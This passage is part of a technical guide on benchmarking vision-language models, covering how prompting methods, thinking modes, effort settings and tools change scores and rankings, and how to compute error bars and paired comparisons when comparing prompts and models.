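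The table from Yang and colleagues therefore compares methods with different resources. Few-shot CoT, active prompting and CAMS use labelled examples, while zero-shot CoT and self-consistency do not. The 19-point gap between zero-shot CoT and CAMS for Llama combines the effects of labelled examples, a clearer answer format and the selection rule. Randomly chosen examples close 16.6 points of that gap, so the selection rule can account for at most 2.4 points.

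A fair test of a selection rule compares it with random selection, using the same number of exemplars, the same template and solutions of the same quality. Both methods should be run with several sets of exemplars, since one set may do well by chance. The comparison should also include the computation used for selection. Before testing on VQAv2 and TextVQA, CAMS sampled ten answers to each of 10,000 training questions. That is 100,000 answers per benchmark for each model, none of which random selection needs.

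The same applies to the elicitation gap. If the stated methods include few-shot prompts, the budget should set how many labelled examples the evaluator may use and how many model calls the evaluator may make to choose them.

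## Models that reason without being asked

Adding "think step by step" to a reasoning model's prompt usually changes little, because the model writes out its reasoning anyway. Settings, such as whether its thinking mode is on, affect its accuracy more. More thinking usually raises scores on mathematics and logic tasks, but its effect on perception tasks is smaller and less consistent.

### From an instruction to a setting

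Alibaba released each Qwen3-VL model in two versions, Instruct and Thinking, and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes their training. Alibaba first trained the Instruct version on ordinary answers and the Thinking version on long worked solutions, about half of them to questions with images. It discarded mathematics problems with pictures if a Qwen model could solve them without the picture. It then trained its smaller models on text written by a stronger model. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, partly on problems whose answers a program can check.

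An evaluator can control this kind of reasoning in several ways:

- A thinking mode turns the extended reasoning on or off. Sometimes, as with Qwen3-VL, the two modes are separate models.
- An effort setting asks for more or less work. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's model of that name has high, medium and low effort, with high as the default.
- A thinking budget caps the number of reasoning tokens, while an output limit caps the reasoning and the answer together.

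A low output limit can easily distort a test's results. Alibaba allowed at least 32,768 tokens per output when it tested Qwen3-VL on text-only tasks. Sammani and colleagues allowed 1,024, which is reasonable for a prompted chain of thought but could cut off a reasoning model long before it answers.

### What "answer with the letter only" now means

Many reasoning models keep their reasoning separate from the reply, and some services hide it. A model told to answer with one letter can therefore write thousands of tokens of reasoning first and still follow the instruction. Direct prompting controls the form of the reply, but evaluators can no longer infer from it how much the model reasoned before answering.

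If the model reasons under both prompts, the measured prompt effect will be close to zero however much the reasoning improves accuracy, as with Kimi k1.5 on MME-CoT. To check for this, an evaluator has to count the hidden reasoning tokens as well as those in the reply.

Recent models don't always reason without being asked. GPT-5.2 gained 30 points in MMStar's mathematics category when Sammani and colleagues asked it to think step by step. A gain that large suggests that they ran it with little or no built-in reasoning. A reader can't tell from a model's name alone whether its score reflects built-in reasoning.

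### "Think step by step" on text questions

The best-known test of the instruction on reasoning models comes from the Wharton School and uses only text. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions. They asked each question 25 times with each of three prompts. One prompt required an answer "without any explanation or thinking", another included "Think step by step", and the third added no instruction.

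Compared with the direct prompt, "Think step by step" had these effects on average accuracy:

| Model | Type | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Non-reasoning | +13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Non-reasoning | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | Non-reasoning | +4.4 (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | +3.1 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | −3.3 |

The instruction made the non-reasoning models take 35 to 600 percent longer, adding about 5 to 15 seconds. The reasoning models took 20 to 80 percent longer, which added 10 to 20 seconds because they were slower to begin with. These figures support Meincke and colleagues' conclusion that the gains for reasoning models rarely justify the wait.

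They also counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 runs. By this measure, Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped 17.2 points, or 34 questions, with the step-by-step prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped 13.1 points. The measure is very strict, because a model that answers a question correctly 99 percent of the time has only a 78 percent chance of getting it right in all 25 runs. A small increase in variability can therefore lower this count substantially even while average accuracy rises.

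Many of the non-reasoning models wrote out some reasoning even without an added instruction, so part of the gain in the table comes from measuring against a baseline that forbade reasoning. For reasoning models, the results show only the effect of the added sentence. Measuring what built-in reasoning contributes requires changing the reasoning setting or the model.

### Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL

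The technical report gives scores for both versions of six models, and this table lists the Instruct score first. MathVision and MMMU-Pro contain mainly reasoning questions, RealWorldQA tests spatial perception, and OCRBench tests reading text in images. Scores are percentages except for OCRBench, which is scored out of 1,000.

| Model | MathVision | MMMU-Pro | RealWorldQA | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
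| Qwen3-VL-2B | 31.6 → 45.9 | 36.5 → 42.5 | 63.9 → 69.5 | 858 → 792 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 51.6 → 60.0 | 53.2 → 57.0 | 70.9 → 73.2 | 881 → 808 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.9 → 62.7 | 55.9 → 60.4 | 71.5 → 73.5 | 896 → 819 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 60.2 → 65.7 | 60.4 → 63.0 | 73.7 → 77.4 | 903 → 839 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.4 → 70.2 | 65.3 → 68.1 | 79.0 → 78.4 | 895 → 855 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 66.5 → 74.6 | 68.1 → 69.3 | 79.2 → 81.3 | 920 → 875 |

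All six Thinking versions did better on the reasoning benchmarks, by an average of 8.7 points on MathVision and 3.5 on MMMU-Pro. Results on the perception benchmarks were mixed. Five of the six did better on RealWorldQA, but all six did worse on OCRBench, by the equivalent of 4 to 8 points, and on CC-OCR, another test of reading text, by 0.7 to 4.5 points.

The RealWorldQA gains are a little surprising, because a prompt to think step by step had lowered the scores of three of the four Qwen3-VL models that Sammani and colleagues tested on that benchmark. Written reasoning evidently doesn't have to reduce accuracy on such questions, and training may teach a model to use it better.

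It would be wrong to read the Instruct scores as direct prompting. Here are the LogicVista scores for three sizes, in percent, with the first two columns from Sammani and colleagues and the last two from Alibaba:

| Model | Direct prompt | CoT prompt | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.9 | 57.6 | 53.2 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6 | 55.1 | 55.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.4 | 66.5 | 62.2 | 70.9 |

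Alibaba's Instruct scores are much closer to the CoT scores than to the direct ones, so its Instruct models probably wrote out some reasoning in their replies. If so, the gap between Instruct and Thinking is the difference between ordinary written reasoning and a longer, trained kind. For the 8B model, that gap is 9.8 points. The gap between answering with only a letter and the Thinking version is 24.5 points, but this figure is only a rough guide because it compares results from two studies with different settings.

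The two versions have different weights, so neither gap is a prompt effect. Alibaba also sampled them differently on text-only tasks. For example, it used a temperature of 0.7 for the largest Instruct model and 0.6 for its Thinking counterpart. It may also have used different sampling settings on the visual benchmarks. The losses on OCRBench could come from any of these differences.

In a smaller comparison that kept the type of prompt the same, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, 2025) gave a CoT prompt to both versions of Kimi-VL-A3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Thinking version scored 45.2 percent on MMMU-Pro, against 38.7 for the other version. On VideoMMMU, a set of questions about educational videos, it scored higher on comprehension (55.1 percent against 41.7) but lower on perception (62.0 against 72.3). Because both versions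 were asked to reason, the differences must come from their training and perhaps from how long they reasoned.

### Changing the setting within one model

A switch within one model comes closer to isolating the reasoning. For comparison with its own models, Alibaba reported scores for three proprietary ones at a lower and a higher setting:

| Model and settings | We-Math | LogicVista | RealWorldQA | OCRBench |
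|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal → high effort | 51.8 → 73.8 | 46.3 → 71.8 | 77.3 → 82.8 | 787 → 810 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, budget of 128 → thinking | 74.5 → 80.6 | 68.7 → 72.0 | 76.0 → 78.0 | 872 → 866 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking off → on | 60.2 → 65.2 | 63.5 → 67.3 | 68.5 → 69.9 | 750 → 764 |

The higher setting raised accuracy more on the two reasoning benchmarks than on the two perception ones for all three models. None of them lost much on OCRBench, which makes it more likely that the Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL lost accuracy there because of their training rather than because reasoning generally interferes with reading text. More thinking also helped on V*, the test of small objects in large images, where GPT-5's accuracy rose from 56.7 to 72.8 percent and Gemini's from 72.7 to 83.8. The CoT prompt that Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B had not helped there.

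The lower settings differ across models. Gemini could still write 128 tokens of reasoning, and Claude with thinking off may have reasoned in its visible reply, as the Instruct models apparently did. These differences might explain why GPT-5 gained 25.5 points on LogicVista and Claude only 3.8.

Some of these pairs also mix sources. On RealWorldQA and MMMU-Pro, only Gemini's higher score comes from Google's own report. Gemini scores 2.4 points lower with thinking on MMMU-Pro (68.8 percent, down from 71.2), but a difference between the two test set-ups could easily produce a gap of that size.

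In later models, too, the effect of thinking depends on the task. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduced BedBench, whose tasks mostly involve objects built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks and shown from two opposite sides. It tested twelve open models, including the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with thinking off and on. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, thinking raised accuracy at counting the distinct colours by 13.9 points on average. Accuracy at counting the blocks of each colour rose only from 0.7 to 1.0 percent, and accuracy at counting all the blocks fell.

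Larger budgets didn't repair the losses. These are average accuracies for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, in percent:

| Task | No thinking | With a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Counting distinct colours | 49.0 | 59.2 (2,048 tokens) |
| Counting all blocks | 37.4 | 19.8 (4,096 tokens) |
| Matching an object to its flat projections | 51.5 | 45.8 (4,096 tokens) |

Guessing with the knowledge that every object had 10 to 15 blocks would give the correct total about 17 percent of the time, and the models did barely better than that with the longest reasoning. Truncation probably isn't the reason, because doubling the token budget from 2,048 to 4,096 changed accuracy on the second and third tasks by less than a point. A model can easily write down and check a list of colours, but if it misjudges how the two views fit together, it can go on reasoning from the mistake. A manual check of 44 reasoning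 traces with wrong answers found a visual misreading in 42 of them.

When thinking was turned on in BedBench, the prompt was also different, with added instructions for breaking each task into steps. The comparison between thinking off and on therefore mixes the effect of the setting with the effect of the prompt, as do many published comparisons of this kind.

### Whether trained reasoning corrects its own mistakes

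Reasoning models often go back over their work, which might let them catch a misreading. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared thinking and instruct models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, both vision-language and text-only. Thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21 to 55 percent of responses, depending on the benchmark, and instruct models in 3 to 15 percent.

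GPT-4o labelled the reasoning failures in each response, such as an invalid inference or a description of something that wasn't in the image. Nyandwi and colleagues then calculated how often a model still reached the correct answer. For vision-language models the results were, in percent:

| Benchmark | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | 8.4 | 23.0 |
| MathVista | 47.5 | 45.9 |
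| MMMU | 33.8 | 32.9 |

Thinking models recovered from failures far more often on visual puzzles, which need little outside knowledge, but not on the other two benchmarks. So a model that often tries to correct itself may still not find its error. GPT-4o saw the reference answers while labelling, which may have made it more likely to find fault with responses that ended in a wrong answer. This probably lowers all the recovery rates, but doesn't necessarily favour either type of model.

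### Are newer models less sensitive to prompts in general?

One 2025 result points that way, but it comes from a narrow test. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, asked six models to sort photographs into ten categories, such as cat or truck, and to answer "unknown" if an image fitted none of them. They compared prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, for the answer alone, or for a caption followed by an answer. This is the share of out-of-category images that each model rejected, in percent:

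| Model | Answer alone | Step by step | Caption first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 49.2 | 71.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 21.5 | 75.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.9 | 78.2 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7 | 96.7 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.4 |

The prompt made almost no difference to the last two models. Wang and Nalisnick describe the less sensitive models as newer and more powerful, but size seems to matter at least as much as age. The three Qwen2.5 models came out together, and the smallest varied by 23 points.

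The task also leaves little room for reasoning to help, since a model that already rejects 99 percent of the odd images can gain at most one point. The test doesn't include questions that need several steps. None of the six models was a reasoning model, and much newer models still gained ten points or more from CoT prompting on WeMath and LogicVista. The result therefore supports a claim only about recognizing unsuitable images and can't be generalized to visual question answering as a whole.

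### How developers report settings and tools

Developers increasingly treat these settings as part of using a model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide to a model released in September 2026, covers effort and thinking behaviour as well as the wording of requests. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, includes the setting in the model's name. Its page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* labels the model "Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort".

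Reporting the effort setting doesn't make two models' scores equivalent, because each developer defines its own labels, such as "high" and "max". Cost is a more useful basis for comparison. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently an AI agent learns unfamiliar games. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent at high effort, at a cost of $20,700. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent at its maximum setting and cost more, at $25,100.

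Tools are separate from both prompts and reasoning. A cropping tool lets the model enlarge part of an image and see detail that no wording can supply. The Qwen3-VL report uses a plus sign to mark scores obtained with tools. On V*, the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.1 percent with tools, and the Thinking version scored 77.5 percent without them. A reader who missed the plus sign could conclude that thinking lowered the score by 12.6 points.

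*Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 79.7 percent without tools on FigQA, a set of questions about figures in biology papers. For its visual tests, Anthropic had added Python image-processing tools to the existing cropping tool and replaced the model that graded the answers, because the old grader had formatting failures. It then retested its earlier models with the new set-up, so that a change of tools or grader wouldn't be mistaken for progress between models.

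Such descriptions can be wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The card had described a change to the grading of BenchCAD, one of its visual benchmarks, but the runs behind the published scores didn't yet include that change.

Test conditions are usually less controlled for competitors' scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that scores for other developers' models generally come from those developers' own results or from public leaderboards. Two scores listed side by side for the same benchmark may therefore come from runs that differ in effort, tools and number of attempts.

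## Comparing models whose best prompts differ

The choice of prompt can change which model scores highest, even when one evaluator runs every model under the same conditions. Using the same prompt for every model doesn't solve this, because a prompt that suits one model may lower another's accuracy. The right comparison depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and many published leads are too small to support any ranking.

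### Changes of order in published tables

With direct prompting, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 47.5 percent on LogicVista and Qwen3-VL-4B scores 40.9 percent. With CoT prompting, the larger model scores 56.0 percent and the smaller one 57.6 percent. Sammani and colleagues used the same 448 questions both times, so the larger model went from 30 more correct answers than the smaller one to 7 fewer. A difference of seven questions could easily be luck, so this is some evidence that the larger model loses its lead with CoT prompting, but not that the smaller one is better.

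The choice of prompt can also change the size of the gap between two models. Qwen3-VL-8B leads Qwen2.5-VL-7B on LogicVista by 1.6 points with direct prompting and by 17.0 points with CoT prompting. An evaluator who used only direct prompting would conclude that the newer generation had hardly improved at logic. Part of the 17.0-point gap arises because the CoT prompt, "Think step by step", works poorly for the older model. With plan-and-solve prompting, the best single-call method for both models, the gap is 13.6 points.

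Switching from direct to CoT prompting on LogicVista reverses the order of 14 of the 78 pairs among the thirteen models and turns 3 into ties. Qwen3-VL-32B moves from fourth place to first, almost 9 points ahead of the next model. On WeMath, Qwen2.5-VL-72B leads the other models by 7 points with direct prompting but ranks fifth with CoT prompting.

The choice of prompt can also change which model scores higher on perception benchmarks. On RealWorldQA, Molmo2-8B leads Qwen3-VL-8B by 75.3 to 69.5 percent with direct prompting but trails it by half a percentage point with CoT prompting.

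The 61-prompt study by Ismithdeen and colleagues gives a similar result for wording. With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o comes sixth of ten models on MMStar, behind several open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It comes second when each model gets its own best prompt.

Some changes in ranking reflect scoring more than differences between the models. In the CAMS study by Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranks second of three models on ScienceQA with zero-shot CoT prompting. It scores 40.2 percent, compared with 41.1 for LLaVA and 38.1 for Llama 3.2 Vision. With random exemplars, Qwen scores 83.4 percent and leads by 23 points. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen led Llama with or without exemplars, so the near-tie in the CAMS study probably comes from the scoring problems described earlier.

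Rankings seem steadier when they average over many benchmarks. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven text-only benchmarks with five prompting methods. When each model got its best method, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead. But the models' average scores were in the same order under all five methods, although the gap between the top two, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shrank from 6.1 to 3.4 points. This stability is useful only to someone who wants a general ranking, because an average can hide the difference a user cares about.

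### One prompt for every model

Giving every model the same prompt measures only how well each one does with that prompt. Vals AI (2026), a company that tests models independently, took this approach on its *MMMU Pro* leaderboard. It tested every model with the CoT prompt from the benchmark's repository, a temperature of 0 and one attempt per question. The output limit was 8,192 tokens, or 16,384 for models with a thinking mode.

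Testing every model with the same prompt takes little effort and is easy to reproduce. It prevents anyone from favouring a model by spending longer on its prompt, and the result is relevant to people who will send the same request to whichever model they have.

Any shared prompt suits some models better than others. Vals AI lists Qwen 3.5 Plus at 22.77 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from random guessing on four-option questions, although the smaller Qwen 3.5 Flash scores 81.91 percent. The most likely cause is a formatting, answer-extraction or connection failure. The evaluator must then either leave a meaningless score in the table or repair the set-up for one model, which breaks the rule that every model gets the same set-up.

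Models given the same prompt also use different amounts of tokens and time. On that leaderboard, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 88.96 percent with about 3,000 tokens and 6 seconds per question, while Kimi K2.6 scored 86.30 percent with about 10,200 tokens and 4 minutes per question.

Comparing scores reported under the same benchmark name can also mislead, because they may come from different forms of the questions. For MMMU-Pro, Vals AI used only the four-option form, on which an August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 64.0 percent. The official score uses the two harder forms, on which the May 2024 version scored 51.9 percent.

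### The best prompt for each model

The alternative is to test each model with a prompt that suits it. Yue and colleagues do this on a small scale for MMMU-Pro by reporting the higher of each model's direct and CoT scores. Using a single prompt for every model would have understated the accuracy of either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did better with CoT prompting, or VILA-1.5-40B, which did worse with it.

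For tests with images, *TP-Eval* (2024) proposes searching for a separate prompt for each model. It reports that similar changes in wording affected two models differently on a task of detecting missing helmets.

Businesses have a more practical reason to compare models with tuned prompts. They usually tune the prompt for whichever model they adopt, so a test with an untuned prompt doesn't measure the model as they would use it. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, tested how much tuning matters with five models from 2024 on eight text datasets, five of them from a company's own work. A program rewrote the instructions for each model, using a few training examples, and kept a new version only if it did better on separate validation questions.

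They compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, corrected for ties. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It averaged 0.23 over the eight datasets. It was 0.95 on a dataset about routing requests to the right service, where the ranking hardly changed, and −0.40 on another dataset. For comparison, tau between the direct and CoT rankings of the 13 vision-language models on LogicVista is about 0.6.

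The low average is weaker evidence than it looks. Five models make only ten pairs, so a few close scores that swap order by chance can change tau a lot. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimization once, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary between runs, and they didn't include reasoning models. Their recommendation still makes sense for a company choosing a model, which will have to write a prompt anyway.

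Scoring each model on its best prompt has a serious weakness as a rule for public leaderboards, because the score depends on how hard somebody searched for that prompt. A developer may test hundreds of prompts on its own model and use the default prompt for its rivals. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this for embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search, and found that giving one model its best prompt while leaving the rest on their defaults was enough to change the ranking. This can happen without anyone intending harm, because developers naturally report the prompt that worked best during development.

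When a paper publishes only a model's highest score across prompts, readers also can't see the scores it was chosen from. Yue and colleagues report scores for 13 models on the screenshot form of MMMU-Pro both in their main results and in a separate test of a third prompt, which asks the model to write out the question before solving it. All 13 main scores match the scores under the third prompt. But GPT-4o mini and LLaVA-NeXT-72B did slightly better without the extra instruction, so the main table doesn't always contain the higher score. The differences are under a point, and readers can find them only because the paper includes the separate test.

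### The best result within an equal budget

A third rule limits the money or time used per question and takes each model's best result within that limit. This suits someone who has a fixed amount of either and wants the most correct answers. It also allows a fair comparison between a large model that answers once and a small one that answers ten times.

The figures from Sammani and colleagues can be used to compare all three rules on the same two models. The times are averages over five benchmarks, so they are only approximate for LogicVista.

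| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-72B (%) | Qwen3-VL-4B (%) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common prompt: direct | 47.5 | 40.9 | 72B, by 30 questions |
| Common prompt: CoT | 56.0 | 57.6 | 4B, by 7 |
| Common prompt: structured CoT | 59.8 | 56.7 | 72B, by 14 |
| Best single-call prompt for each | 59.8 | 57.6 | 72B, by 10 |
| Best of all methods tested | 59.8 | 63.0 | 4B, by 14 |
| Best within 12 seconds | 56.0 | 58.7 | 4B, by 12 |
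| Best within 20 seconds | 59.8 | 58.7 | 72B, by 5 |
| Best within 50 seconds | 59.8 | 63.0 | 4B, by 14 |

The most accurate model changes as the time limit rises because the models can finish different prompting methods within each limit. In 12 seconds, the 72B model can finish ordinary CoT prompting but not the structured version. In 50 seconds, the 4B model can finish a vote over ten chains, which would take the 72B model 86 seconds.

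The unit used for the limit matters as much as its size. The 72B model needed two graphics processors and the 4B model needed one. If the limit is set in processor-seconds instead of waiting time, the 4B model scores higher at every limit of about 6 processor-seconds or more. A limit based on price per token could give a different result again, and prices change. Because a single limit can favour either model, evaluators should plot accuracy against the time, computation or money used where possible.

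For a general comparison of vision-language models, the most useful minimum is to run every model with both direct and CoT prompts and publish both scores. This shows the largest known prompt effect with only two runs per model. In the text-only results of Aali and colleagues, adding CoT raised the average over models and benchmarks from 61.4 to 66.2 percent, and two automatic prompt optimizers raised it no higher than 66.3. A longer prompt search is worthwhile mainly when someone is choosing a model for a particular job.

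### Error bars for one score

Only the 30-question lead in the table above is large enough to take seriously, and judging that requires a standard error. For questions scored 0 or 1, with accuracy p on n questions,

```
SE = sqrt(p × (1 − p) / n)

p = 0.55, n = 1730:
SE = sqrt(0.55 × 0.45 / 1730) = 0.012, or 1.2 points
```

A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so here it runs from 52.7 to 57.3 percent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones, so the interval shows how far the score might move if the benchmark had contained other questions from that pool. It doesn't cover errors in the answer key or in extracting the model's answers.

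If two models' scores each have a standard error of 1.2 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of sqrt(1.2² + 1.2²), or 1.7 points. A lead of less than about 3.3 points could then be chance. Scores near 100 percent vary less. The top model on the Vals AI leaderboard scored 90.64 percent, with a standard error of 0.7 points, and by the same method none of the next five models is clearly behind it.

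The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which isn't true when several of them concern one image. If the model misreads that image, it may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. On a text benchmark with many questions per passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. MMMU-Pro also has related questions, since the same 1,730 questions appear in two forms. Counting them as 3,460 independent questions would give a standard error of 0.85 points at 55 percent accuracy, which is too small if a model tends to get both forms right or both wrong.

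Random sampling of answers adds noise, which an evaluator can reduce by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it in half. More repeats can't bring the total reduction above two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

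Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make repeated scores agree, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that low temperature. At temperature 0, the model always gets a true/false question right if it would otherwise do so 60 percent of the time, and always gets it wrong if it would otherwise be right 40 percent of the time. Repeated scores then agree, but scores differ more between questions, and the average may change too.

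### Comparing two prompts on the same questions

A comparison of two prompts normally uses the same questions for both, which allows a more precise calculation. Suppose a new prompt changes 120 of 1,000 answers from wrong to right and 80 from right to wrong. Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference, so

```
gain = (120 − 80) / 1000 = 0.04, or 4 points

SE   = sqrt(((120 + 80) / 1000 − 0.04²) / 1000)
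     = 0.014, or 1.4 points
```

The 95 percent interval runs from 1.2 to 6.8 points, so the gain is probably real. If the evaluator had known only that accuracy rose from 55 to 59 percent, the calculation for independent scores would have given a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval from −0.3 to 8.3. The paired calculation is more precise because a question's difficulty moves both scores in the same direction, and this shared variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

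Pairing helps less when many answers change. If 400 answers had improved and 360 had got worse, the gain would still be 4 points, but its standard error would be 2.8. Readers can't distinguish these cases from a table that gives only the two accuracies, so evaluators should also report how many answers improved and how many got worse.

Aali and colleagues used McNemar's test on the same kind of data. The test uses only the questions whose result changed, and it gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For a split of 120 to 80, that probability is about 0.6 percent.

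The same method works for comparing two models under one prompt. On small benchmarks, averaging several answers to each question as well can greatly reduce the standard error. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports a paired standard error of about 4 points with one answer per problem and 1 to 2 points when several are averaged.

A claim that a prompt changes the order of two models needs one more step. The evaluator has to compare their prompt effects:

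```
difference in effects = (A with CoT − A direct) − (B with CoT − B direct)
```

On LogicVista, CoT prompting raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by 16.7 points and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's by 8.5, a difference of about 8.3. If the four scores are independent, the standard error of this difference is 4.7 points, so the difference is suggestive but could be due to chance. The corresponding difference between Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B is 15.4 points, more than three standard errors. Per-question scores would allow a paired calculation, which would probably be more precise.

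Comparing many models also produces some apparent differences by chance. If 78 pairs of models were equally good, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would find about four significant differences on average. Aali and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, which few leaderboards do.

### Picking the best of ten prompts

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 55 percent under each of ten prompts. On 1,000 test questions, each score has a standard error of 1.6 points, so some prompts will look better than others. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

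```
expected highest score = 55 + 1.54 × 1.57 = 57.4 percent
```

The evaluator would report a gain of 2.4 points from choosing a prompt, although the choice made no difference. In practice the inflation is smaller, because the evaluator tests all ten prompts on the same questions, so chance errors in their scores tend to go in the same direction. If the correlation between the scores is 0.5, the expected inflation falls to 1.7 points.

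Trying more prompts on one model than on another can create a false ranking. If a developer tries ten prompts on its own model and one on an equally good rival, its own model will appear to lead by about 2 points.

The same calculation applies to the MMStar results of Ismithdeen and colleagues. If all 59 prompts were equally good, the best score on 1,500 questions would exceed the true one by roughly 2 to 3 points by chance. The open models whose best prompt beat the baseline by about a point may therefore have gained nothing. GPT-4o's 11-point gain is far too large to explain this way.

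A development set prevents the inflation. The evaluator could use 300 of the 1,000 questions to choose a prompt and test it on the other 700. The chosen prompt's score on the 300 questions will be too high, by 3 or 4 points in this example, but the evaluator reports only its score on the 700. The expected value of that score is the true value, 55 percent. The smaller test set raises the standard error from 1.6 to 1.9 points.

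Both prompt-optimization studies searched for prompts without using the test questions. Sadjoli and colleagues used at most 100 validation questions to choose instructions, and Aali and colleagues used at most 100 for each benchmark. At that size, a score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the choice between two similar prompts is close to random. Choosing this way wastes effort but doesn't inflate the test score. The headline comparison by Aali and colleagues is still somewhat inflated, because it takes each model's highest test score among five methods.

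The development and test sets have to stay separate until the evaluation is finished. An evaluator who changes the prompt after a disappointing test score and then tests again is using the test set for development.

### Retesting only the errors

A medical study from early 2026 shows another way to overstate a prompt's effect. *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 200 cases from a weekly quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case has a picture, a short patient history and several possible answers. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a reasoning model, did best, with 188 correct.

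They then tried two new prompts on the 12 cases it had missed. A CoT prompt with five prescribed stages, from observation to conclusion, produced the right answer in 6 cases, and a prompt with three examples did so in 7. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simple prompting techniques corrected over half of the errors.

The test could only have shown an improvement or no change, because the model had no correct answers left to lose. The effect of the CoT prompt on the full set is

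```
prompt effect = (6 − L) / 200
```

where L is the number of the 188 correct answers that the new prompt would have turned into errors. If L is 0, accuracy rises from 94 to 97 percent. If L is 6, only about 3 percent of the correct answers, the effect is zero. Nobody measured L.

Rerunning the original prompt might have fixed some of the errors too. Zhou and colleagues used the chat website with its default settings, where answers can vary from run to run. A hypothetical model that always gets 176 cases right and has an even chance on each of the other 24 would miss 12 on average in the first run. Rerunning those 12 with the same prompt would correct about 6, but the model's expected score on a full second run would still be 188. This hypothetical model reproduces the result for the CoT prompt exactly, without any prompt effect.

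The three exemplars were almost certainly also in the test set. They came from the quizzes of 15, 22 and 29 May 2025, and the test cases ran from 5 August 2021 to 29 May 2025. A weekly series over that period has exactly 200 cases. A full retest would have had to leave out the exemplars, because the prompt contained their answers.

The new prompts may still have helped. To measure their effect, Zhou and colleagues would have had to run both the old and new prompts on every remaining case. Rerunning the old prompt is a null test, a comparison in which the true difference is known to be zero. If the old prompt also fixes 6 of the 12 errors on a second run, there is no reason to credit the new one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test on two samples from the same model.

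### A procedure for comparing models

1. Decide what the comparison is for, and choose a common prompt, the best prompt for each model or the best result within a budget. Write down the allowed methods and the budget before testing.
2. Divide the questions into a development set and a test set. Keep questions about the same image in the same set.
3. On the development set, check that the extraction rule can read each model's answers. If the rule allows separate prompts, try the same number of candidates on every model and choose one for each.
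4. Run the chosen prompts on the whole test set. Include direct prompting and one common CoT prompt for every model, and run at least one prompt a second time without changes.
5. Save the score for every question. Count the answers gained and lost in each comparison, and calculate paired standard errors, clustered by image where necessary. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, is designed for question-level data of this kind.
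6. Claim that one model leads another only if the interval for their difference excludes zero. To claim that a prompt changed their order, also test the difference between their prompt effects.

### What to report

- The exact model versions and test dates, with the thinking setting, tools, temperature and output limit
- The full text of every prompt, including exemplars and the source of their answers
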